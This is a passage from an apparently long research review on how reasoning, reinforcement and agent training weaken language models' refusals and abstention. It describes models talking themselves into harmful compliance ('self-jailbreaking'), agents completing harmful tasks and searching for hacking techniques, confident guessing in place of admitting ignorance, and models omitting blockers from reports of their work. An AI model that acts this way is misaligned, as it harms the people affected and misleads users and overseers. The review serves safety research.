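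This is causal evidence that the heads help produce harmful answers. The evidence that the model intends to refuse until the last moment is weaker. In the probe's training examples, every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so a high score could mean only that the model recognizes harm. The probe was also trained only on activations from the end of the trace, so its readings in the middle are less reliable.

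In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities in Qwen3-4B. One probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and it worked well throughout. Another compared harmful requests that the model refused with ones that it fulfilled, and the scores for these two groups overlapped within the reasoning trace. The steady signal that Yin and colleagues found may therefore mostly reflect recognition of harm rather than a settled decision to refuse.

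### An earlier drop

Refusal may also weaken much earlier. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used refusal directions to compare three of DeepSeek's distilled models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. The refusal signal was partly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request, but it dropped sharply in the distilled models at the first token of the reply.

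The researchers tested whether this matters by forcing the trace to begin with the word "Safety". Harmful compliance on StrongReject fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Strengthening the refusal signal directly at that token worked about as well. These results resemble the earlier finding that a chat model's refusals depend heavily on its opening words.

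The first token doesn't fully determine whether a model refuses, though. Most replies began with a word like "Okay", including some that ended in a refusal. The 7B model had the smallest drop of the three, yet it complied more often than the 8B model. Like DeepSeek's 1.5B version, the 7B model started from a mathematics model, which may account for part of its drop.

Both groups studied the same 7B and 8B distilled models, so their different measurements probably explain why one found a late drop and the other an early one. Yang and colleagues tracked how far the signal fell below another model's, while Yin and colleagues used a probe that may partly measure recognition of harm.

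### Self-persuasion

Yong and Bach examined reasoning traces and found that models often invent a reason to comply, which the researchers call self-jailbreaking. For example, a model asked to help with a theft may note that theft is illegal, assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses, and then help, even though the user has said nothing of the kind. In other traces, the model assumes that the request is for a story or for teaching.

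This happened in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters after training on harmless subjects such as mathematics and programming. The models probably didn't copy the excuses from that training, since the 1,000 examples used to train the s1.1 models contained none of the phrases common in the excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful replies, depending on the model, so the rest need another explanation. The pattern may also be less common in newer models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* reports that reasoning stayed largely safe on most prompts in all four models tested, but when the reasoning did turn harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too.

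To see what the excuses do inside a model, Yong and Bach used the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direct parent of s1.1-7B, to compute one direction that tracks willingness to comply and another that tracks how harmful the model perceives a request to be. At the last token of a harmful request, the signal along the compliance direction was strongly positive in s1.1-7B and strongly negative in its parent. So the reasoning training had made the model more inclined to comply before it wrote any excuses.

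The excuses then pushed it further. In 102 cases, the researchers stopped the trace at a self-jailbreaking sentence and regenerated that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, leaving all the earlier text unchanged. They measured how each version changed the two signals:

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

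Because only the sentence differed, this is good evidence that the excuses cause the internal changes. It doesn't show how often removing an excuse would change the final answer. In a separate test, Yong and Bach strengthened the perceived-harm signal just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. That shows the signal can control refusal, but strengthening it might produce refusals even if its earlier fall didn't cause the compliance.

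A model can produce an excuse for complying with a harmful request and still refuse. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 safety-reasoning examples added to its training data, harmful compliance fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe replies still contained a self-jailbreaking attempt. Its compliance signal was also lower, which suggests that an excuse leads to compliance mainly when the model is already inclined to comply.

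### Shared neurons

Training on harmless mathematics can change a model's willingness to comply, which neither the excuses nor the drops in refusal explain. Yan and colleagues propose that reasoning and safety rely on some of the same neurons, so training one disturbs the other.

They first measured the effect of the training in eight models, using 300 harmful requests. Training on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, raised harmful compliance by about 5 points on average, but the effect varied widely. Compliance rose by 14.2 points in Mixtral-8x7B and 11.3 in Mistral-7B, while in four other models it changed by less than one point. As a control, the researchers kept the same kind of input but had the models copy text from it instead of reasoning. This changed harmful compliance by −0.05 points, so exposure to the wording of mathematics problems doesn't explain the rise.

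The style of reasoning mattered too. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite the solutions to include shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess instead of checking it. Training on these raised harmful compliance by about 15 points on average, compared with about 2 points for solutions rewritten to avoid the shortcuts. This might connect the training to self-persuasion, since supposing that a user has good intentions is also a way of confirming a first guess, but the researchers didn't test that connection.

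To find neurons important for safety, they rewrote each harmful request so that the model would clearly refuse it, and then selected the neurons whose activity increased most. Next they switched those neurons off, and for comparison they switched off the same number of random neurons:

| Neurons switched off | Change in harmful compliance | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for safety | +13.3 points | −18.2 points |
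| Random | −2.2 points | −7.3 points |

The selected neurons therefore affect both refusal and mathematics, but they may not be specialized for either. Neurons that respond strongly to a change in a request might matter for many tasks, so switching them off could make the model worse in general.

The researchers also needed evidence that training damages refusals through these neurons. For this they defined a score called reciprocal activation shift:

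$$\text{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}\,\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}+\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}}.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}$ measures how much activations shrink on harmful requests during training, and $\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}$ measures how much they grow on mathematics problems. The score is high only when both changes are large.

The score's correlation with the rise in harmful compliance was 0.89 in Qwen3-4B, 0.71 in both OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and only 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini. KL divergence did worse on average, and its correlation in Mistral-7B was −0.80, which is further reason to doubt it as a general warning sign.

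All of this evidence is correlational. The Qwen3-4B figure comes from eight training checkpoints, and any two quantities that grow during training will tend to correlate. The score could therefore correlate with the damage even if the shared neurons didn't cause it.

### Penalizing movement along a safety direction

If reasoning training weakens refusals by shifting a model's activations, preventing that shift should preserve refusals. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026). They trained both models on 10,000 solutions with reasoning traces from the AM-DeepSeek data set.

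Before training, they computed a safety direction $\hat{S}_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ by comparing activations for refusals and compliant answers to the same 520 harmful requests. They also computed a reasoning direction from correct and incorrect solutions. In the middle and later layers, the two directions pointed slightly away from each other, so a change that improves reasoning could slightly weaken safety.

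The researchers measured how far training had moved the activations along the safety direction,

$$d_\ell=(h_\ell^{\text{new}}-h_\ell^{\text{old}})\cdot\hat{S}_\ell,$$

and added a penalty for that movement to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}d_\ell^{\,2}.$$

$M$ is the set of layers the penalty covers, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Because the penalty squares the movement, it discourages shifts toward refusal as well as away from it. It does not directly penalize movement in other directions.

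| Model | Harmful compliance | Replies with a reasoning trace | Harmful share of those replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 10.0% | 0% | |
| 3B after ordinary training | 20.3% | 46% | 42% |
| 3B with the penalty | 10.0% | 100% | 10% |
| 7B before training | 13.3% | 0% | |
| 7B after ordinary training | 25.3% | 60% | 39% |
| 7B with the penalty | 11.3% | 18% | 42% |

The penalty returned both models to roughly their original harmful compliance rates, but the replies look less reassuring than the rates. The 7B model mostly stopped writing reasoning traces, and when it did write one, its answer was harmful about as often as before the penalty. Of the 3B model's 300 replies, 181 got stuck in repetitive loops. The scoring counted all 181 as refusals, although 56 of them contained some harmful content.

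Harmful compliance also did not fall steadily as the penalty increased. For the 3B model, it was 7.7% at $\gamma=0.01$, 18.0% at $\gamma=0.1$ and 10.0% at $\gamma=0.5$, the value used in the table. If movement along the safety direction were the main cause of the damage, a stronger penalty should reduce harmful compliance more consistently.

A second pair of probes supports the idea that models keep recognizing harm. After ordinary training, one probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy. The other, which predicted which harmful requests the model would refuse, was no longer more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. It had been more accurate before training, but that result rests on few examples, since the 3B model had complied with only about 26 of the 300 requests.

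Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B on AM-DeepSeek, and harmful compliance didn't rise in any of them. After training, the 14B model almost never wrote a reasoning trace for a harmful request, which may be why it stayed safe. In the smaller Qwen models, replies without a trace were harmful only 1.9% and 4.2% of the time. But the models may have been more likely to write traces for requests they were already going to fulfill.

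As a control, the researchers trained the 3B model on 10,000 solutions from MetaMathQA, a data set of step-by-step mathematics without marked reasoning traces. Harmful compliance rose only from 10.0% to 12.7%. Training on step-by-step mathematics therefore doesn't always cause a large loss of refusals, but this result doesn't establish that reasoning traces cause one. MetaMathQA differs from AM-DeepSeek in its problems, subjects and format, and the researchers didn't hold solution length constant. The model's reasoning scores also fell, so training on MetaMathQA wasn't a successful reasoning upgrade to compare with.

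### Competing accounts or stages of one process

These explanations can be compatible because most of them concern different moments. Training could disturb neurons that refusal depends on, leaving the model more inclined to comply when it begins a reply. Excuses in the trace could then lower the perceived harm, and attention heads at the end could suppress the remaining refusal signal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that refusal in one distilled model depends jointly on the written trace and the internal activations, which also suggests that no single step decides the outcome.

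If excuses gradually weaken a model's recognition of harm, the late-drop probe's reading should fall during the trace, but it stays steady until the end. This could be because many traces contain no excuse, or because the measurements capture different things. No group has applied all the measurements to the same replies.

The causal experiments don't establish the order of events either. Changing the first token, strengthening the perceived-harm signal after an excuse and switching off the late heads can each restore refusals. This could happen if every step were necessary, but also if refusal were easy to restore at almost any point, whatever had weakened it. The link from shared neurons to lost refusals has the least direct support. A better test would freeze those neurons during mathematics training and check whether the model still refuses afterwards.

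## Does reasoning training make models less willing to say they do not know?

A reasoning model can recognize that a question lacks the information needed to answer it and still give an answer, much as it can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply.

In most direct comparisons so far, reasoning training made models abstain less on unanswerable questions. RLVR seems to make models less willing to abstain, although it did little damage to refusals.

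### Why guessing pays

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of answering a problem correctly, guessing gets an average reward of $0.2\times1+0.8\times0=0.2$, while abstaining gets 0. Guessing would still have a higher average reward if the chance were 1%, so a model never gains by abstaining under this scheme.

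Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose paying +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

on average. At 20% confidence and $\lambda=1$ this is $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so abstaining is better. The two options break even when $p(1+\lambda)=\lambda$, which gives the confidence below which a model should abstain:

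$$p^{\star}=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a guess is worth making only when its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth making only if the penalty is below 0.25.

Cho and colleagues' theorem predicts that RLVR leaves refusals unchanged but makes models abstain less on mathematics problems, because there the reward favors guessing over abstaining. For example, if a model abstains on half its attempts at a problem and guesses on the rest with a 20% chance of being right, then with $\beta=0.1$ the ideal policy multiplies the weight of guessing by $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx7.4$, and abstention falls from 50% to 12%.

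This arithmetic covers only problems that have an answer, which are normally the only kind in the training data. Any loss of abstention on unanswerable questions is therefore a side effect of training on answerable ones. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to SFT, which involves no reward, but a model could still learn to answer every question by imitating thousands of solutions that all end in an answer.

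### Questions without an answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, put together more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. They sorted the cases that call for abstention into six types:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training data ended, which Kini and colleagues also tested
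- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions that leave out a necessary fact
- questions whose intent is unclear

One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The main measure is recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstains. Abstaining includes asking for the missing fact or expressing real uncertainty. A small Llama model graded the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

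The researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from: s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and DeepSeek's distilled 70B model with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Abstention recall dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even on mathematics and science questions, where s1.1 had become more accurate, so a failed upgrade doesn't explain the decline. The s1.1 model also had the largest rise in harmful compliance in Cho and colleagues' study, which means the same training weakened both its refusals and its abstention.

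Both of these models learned by imitation. For RLVR, the evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open series whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Recall mostly improved through SFT and preference training, then fell after RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following. On questions with a missing fact, however, recall had already fallen sharply during SFT. The pattern was similar at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The comparison is clean because each checkpoint was trained directly from the previous one, but it covers only one developer's training recipe.

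Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six more pairs, using a prompt that warned of possible missing information. The instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models did worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. But at least one pair doesn't firmly support this, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 may not have been trained from the Instruct model it was compared with.

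More thinking time can reduce abstention even when the weights stay the same. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits of 512 to 4,096 tokens and forced it to answer. With higher limits, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's distilled model followed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

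The models often detect that information is missing. Their traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of a trace. Some then supplied the information themselves, for example by estimating a typical number of students on a campus and using it in the calculation. This resembles the invented excuses in self-jailbreaking, though nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

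### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement learning alone affects abstention. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the answer was unknown. All four models abstained less often on unanswerable questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already poor at abstaining, and its abstention rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%.

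Next they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a key condition, making a key condition ambiguous, or introducing a contradiction. The models received the reward on these problems only if they answered "I don't know." The table gives the results for the two instruction-tuned models.

| Test | Qwen 7B, ordinary training | Qwen 7B, 10% unanswerable | Llama 8B, ordinary training | Llama 8B, 10% unanswerable |
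|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstention** | | | | |
| Word problems (UMWP) | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Altered competition problems | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| Factual questions (SelfAware) | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| **Accuracy** | | | | |
| School problems (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The gains are very large and the loss of accuracy is modest. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, citing the results on factual questions, which look nothing like the training problems. But all 1,032 of those questions were unanswerable, and the tests of accuracy covered only mathematics. A model that now says "I don't know" to every factual question would also score close to 100%. The scoring accepted only that exact phrase in the answer box, so a model that explained the missing fact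 in other words got no credit.

The repair also leaves part of the original incentive in place. Suppose a model thinks a problem has probability $q$ of being unanswerable, and that it would get the problem right with probability $p$ if an answer exists. Abstaining earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so abstaining is better when

$$q>\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

At $p=0.2$, the model should abstain once it thinks the probability $q$ that the problem has no answer is above about 17%. If it is sure that an answer exists, $q$ is zero and it should guess, however unlikely it is to be right. A model trained with this reward learns to spot questions that have no answer, but not to admit when it doesn't know an answer that exists.

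Adding unanswerable problems to the training data worked better for some models than others. When they made up 10% of the data, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B abstained on only 4% of the UMWP problems. It didn't learn to abstain reliably until the share was 30%.

### Penalizing wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when it doesn't know. Mohamadi and colleagues first tried telling 11 leading models about such a penalty. The models answered school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions under stated penalties of up to 100 points, with permission to abstain. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that always answers and is wrong 10% of the time averages $0.9-10=-9.1$ points per question, compared with 0 if it never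 answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a system prompt that described when a model should abstain. The two results are compatible because their prompt told the model how to recognize an unanswerable question, while a stated penalty helps only if the model can judge its own chance of being right and act on it.

Training with the penalty worked much better than announcing it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With $\lambda=1$, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. It had learned to tell which puzzles it could solve. At $\lambda=20$, it abstained on every puzzle.

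For Qwen3.5-4B on harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems, most of which it could have solved.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward $r$ for abstaining. A model should then answer only if its probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p-(1-p)>r$, or $p>(1+r)/2$. They tested two models on about 100 medical questions with four options each, so the percentages are rough.

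| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen3-4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The arithmetic predicts this pattern quite well. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 guessing scored at least as well as abstaining. Granite was right on about 47% of the questions before training, so once the bar reached 50%, abstaining scored better than its typical answer. Qwen was right on 67.5% before training, so it kept answering many questions even with the bar at 65%.

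With an "I don't know" option but no training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. After training with the highest reward for abstaining, it got 48% right and 10.3% wrong, so it lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. That may be a good trade for medical advice, but probably not for a quiz.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already tries. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training. Training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer left the rate at zero, because there were almost no abstentions to reward. This may also be why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable. If so, restoring abstention after reasoning training has removed it could be harder than preserving it. Jha and colleagues addressed the lack of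 abstentions by first training Granite to imitate them, which raised the rate to 39% but cut correct answers from 46% to 35%.

### Explaining what is missing, and stopping sooner

"I don't know" is not much help to a user who has forgotten to supply a number. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3B Qwen model to abstain and then say what was missing. They first used imitation, then reinforcement learning on a mix of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It received a penalty of 1 for abstaining on an answerable question.

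Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the model correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. The share of answerable questions it wrongly declined rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. When the researchers left the unanswerable questions out of training, abstention fell to 4.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions was about 10 points higher than when they were included. Consistent with Shi and colleagues' results, ordinary training made the model better at mathematics and worse at admitting that a question had no answer.

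The main test used the same data sets as the imitation round, so it probably makes the model look better than it is. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in its training, abstention rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%. Without retraining, adding five examples to the original model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised its abstention on the main test from 9.4% to 59.2%. The original model therefore already had much of the ability to abstain, although with the prompt it answered fewer of the solvable questions correctly than the trained model did.

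Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to make use of the fact that models spot missing information early. Their reward is

$$0.5+0.5\,a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92.

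Across four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, training with a correctness reward plus an extra term to shorten reasoning raised abstention recall by 0.175 on average and made the traces 44% shorter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. The shorter reasoning may not explain much of the improvement in abstention, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and a reward for correctness alone on the same data also improved abstention while barely shortening the traces. The clearest benefit of the extra term is shorter traces. A cruder penalty on length shortened them further but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

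### Guessing in current models

Models released in late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum reasoning effort. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had given 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

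A model with a higher rate can still make fewer false statements in total. If a model knows 70 of 100 answers and guesses on 59% of the other 30, it makes about 18 errors. A model that knows 40 and guesses on 40% of the other 60 makes 24. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy on this test, so its 59% rate applies to fewer questions than it would for a less knowledgeable model.

The low rates for the Gemini models show that a capable current model doesn't have to guess often. They don't show how Google achieved this or whether reasoning training raised the other models' rates. The firm that ran the models also didn't use the same effort setting for all of them.

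A model working on a long task can also be dishonest by leaving things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

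The cause could be a general tendency to say less, though a comparison between two releases can't show whether it is. OpenAI advertises that the new models use fewer output tokens, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts in a test of questions about code.

### Honesty after other upgrades

Far less is known about how other upgrades affect abstention. DeepSeek's distilled 70B model was also trained to reason, so its result can't separate the effect of distillation from that of reasoning training. Studies of quantization sometimes measure truthfulness, which differs from willingness to abstain. Liang and colleagues list tool use among the settings in which they haven't tested their model.

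Tools also make abstention harder to score. A model without a search engine can't reliably answer a question about last week's news, but the same model with one may answer it easily. For a fair comparison before and after adding tools, evaluators would need to reassess which questions the model should decline, or use only questions that no search could answer.

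## Does giving a model tools weaken its refusals?

A tool is a program that a language model can run by writing a request in a fixed format. To check the weather, for example, the model writes the name of a weather function and a city, the surrounding software runs the function, and the result is added to the model's input. Developers call a model that works through tasks this way an agent. An agent that fails to refuse a harmful request can do the harm itself, for example by deleting a file or sending a threatening email, whereas a chat model produces harmful text that somebody would still have to act on.

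Developers can train a model on examples of tool use, which changes its weights, or they can list the available tools in the prompt, which doesn't. Researchers have tested the two changes separately, and either can weaken refusals in ways that an ordinary chat test can miss.

### Training on harmless agent tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train five instruction-tuned models on demonstrations of harmless agent tasks. They trained three open models on web navigation and, separately, on coding, and trained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash only on coding.

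To test the web agents, the researchers built seven mock websites and asked them to do things like buy illegal goods or post abuse. They gave the coding agents 2,085 harmful tasks, such as deleting a system file that stores user accounts. The table gives the rates before and after training.

| Model | Domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
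| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2% to 22% | 24% to 62% | 32% to 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5% to 17% | 27% to 54% | 3% to 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3% to 7% | 14% to 57% | 3% to 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coding | 72% to 72% | 43% to 66% | 15% to 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | Coding | 23% to 73% | 63% to 72% | 14% to 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 70% to 85% | 58% to 86% | 6% to 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coding | 41% to 70% | 30% to 42% | 40% to 37% |
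| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Coding | 51% to 84% | 50% to 78% | 20% to 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but much of the rise may reflect greater skill. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused 83% of the 63 harmful web tasks. After training, it completed four times as many as before and also refused more (8 instead of 2), so lost refusals can't explain the rise in its completions.

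The refusal column is a better measure of safety. Refusal rates fell by 12 points or more in four of the eight rows, fell slightly in two, and rose in two. They were often low to begin with, possibly because the prompt for web tasks included the instruction to "try your best not to reject user's demand."

Llama's harmful completions on coding tasks rose by 23 points after training, but lost safety may not be the only cause. One table in the paper shows no change in its success on harmless tasks, which would make this the cleanest evidence of lost safety. Another table puts the trained model's success rate on those tasks higher, at 84%, so it may also have become more skilled.

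The study also has no control group trained on ordinary chat data. Training on such data can weaken refusals by itself, so these results don't establish that tool use caused the weakening.

The damage to Llama's refusals showed up in the opening words of its replies. Before training, every refusal it gave to a web task began with "I cannot". The training demonstrations begin with an action instead, and after training the model gave high probabilities to words that start a task. This fits the idea that refusal depends on the first few tokens.

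Hahm and colleagues therefore tried to restore refusals by forcing every reply to begin with "I can't". The trained Llama then refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%. They next automated the search for a better opening. GPT-4o proposed candidates, the researchers scored them on harmless tasks completed plus harmful tasks refused, and the best ones guided the next round.

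The winning prefixes raised refusal rates by an average of 68.3 points on harmful web tasks and 44.6 points on harmful coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by only about 1.8%. Even with a prefix, Llama refused only 36% of harmful coding tasks. Llama refused 79% of harmful web tasks when optimized text was placed at the start of its own reply, compared with 14% when it was placed at the end of the user's prompt.

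Two other studies suggest that the effect of agent training depends on what came before it and on what the study measures. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that harmless tool-use training raised the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in simulated workplace scenarios from 4.6% to 15.5%. That model is much larger than the open ones above, but the scenarios test what an agent does on its own initiative rather than whether it refuses requests.

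*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained to be safe and then trained to be helpful kept 84% of their safety gains, although the experimenters had expected the second stage to undo the first. Perhaps safety training lasts better when it takes place in the agent setting. A direct test would compare it with chat-based safety training followed by the same second stage.

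### Reinforcement learning for search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer questions with a search engine. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The training questions were harmless, and many needed more than one search. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earned 0.3 if the correct answer appeared in the search results.

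The researchers then gave the models 871 harmful requests. An automated judge scored how firmly each model refused and how safe its search queries were, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer.

Refusal hardly changed in ordinary use. With a copy of Wikipedia to search, the 7B Qwen model's refusal score rose from 91.8 before training to 92.5 after, and Llama's rose from 96.2 to 97.1. With Google instead of Wikipedia, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1. A developer who looked only at these scores would probably conclude that the training was safe.

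The search queries were less safe than the refusals. The original Llama model usually refused harmful requests outright and rarely searched. The trained model refused just as firmly, but its queries scored only 41.3 for safety. The 14B Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but 22.8 for search safety. Such a model can refuse to tell a user how to hack a bank and still search for hacking techniques.

The researchers then made the models search before they could refuse, by adding a short piece of text to the prompt or to the start of the reply. Search safety fell by up to 69.6% in Llama (from 37.5 to 11.4) and 68.6% in Qwen (from 72.3 to 22.7). Models that found nothing useful often searched again for something more specific.

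The paper's abstract presents such falls as relative to the instruction-tuned models, but they actually compare each trained model with itself when it is free to refuse first. The instruction-tuned models also searched unsafely when forced to search first:

| Model, when searching first | Search safety before training | Search safety after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 to 37 | 22 to 39 |
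| Llama-3.2-3B | 23 to 28 | 11 to 30 |

The ranges cover different prompts and versions of the test. Training seems to make forced searches less safe, and Yang and colleagues found that the trained model scored lower than the original at each of the first five searches. But the effect of training alone is much smaller than 69.6%.

Forcing a refusal didn't make the searches safe either. When the researchers made Llama's reply open with a refusal and then go straight to a search, its refusal score was about 94, but its search safety score was only 12.8. The likely reason is that the training reward encourages queries that closely resemble the question, since these tend to find the answer when the question is harmless. On a harmful request, the same habit produces a harmful query.

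### A direction for harmful searches

Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in the models' activations that controls this behavior. For Qwen, they took the activations at the point where a search begins and compared the same harmful requests with and without the forced search. For Llama, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

Shifting the original Qwen model's activations along one direction raised search safety from 36.1 to 64.5. The model added phrases such as "legal consequences of" to its queries. The ordinary refusal direction was nearly at right angles to this one, and strengthening it mostly added refusal phrases to the queries. So refusal and the choice of search queries seem to be partly separate processes inside the model.

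By the 200th training step, the models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end of these directions as the original models' did. The paper defines the directions as pointing toward harmful searches, yet it reports that adding them made searches safer, so its description may have a sign reversed.

To prevent the drift, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \hat h_q\cdot\hat d\big).$$

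Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the usual reward for answering the question and $\hat d$ is the harmful search direction. A frozen copy of the original model reads the text up to the start of the search, and $\hat h_q$ is its activation there. The constant $\lambda$, set to 16, controls the penalty's strength. If the activation points away from the harmful direction, the product is negative and the penalty is zero. About 10% of Qwen's harmless training queries had activations pointing toward the harmful direction, which was enough for the penalty to work without any harmful training data.

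After 200 steps, the penalty had undone the damage from search training, returning search safety to the level of the instruction-tuned models with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But that level was low. When forced to search first, the repaired Qwen model scored 39.7, compared with 37.0 for the original, and the repaired Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5.

Yang and colleagues also tried a random direction and found no benefit. They took this as evidence that the specific direction matters, but the product was never positive for the random direction, so the penalty never took effect and the control only shows what happens without one.

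### The same weights with tools switched on

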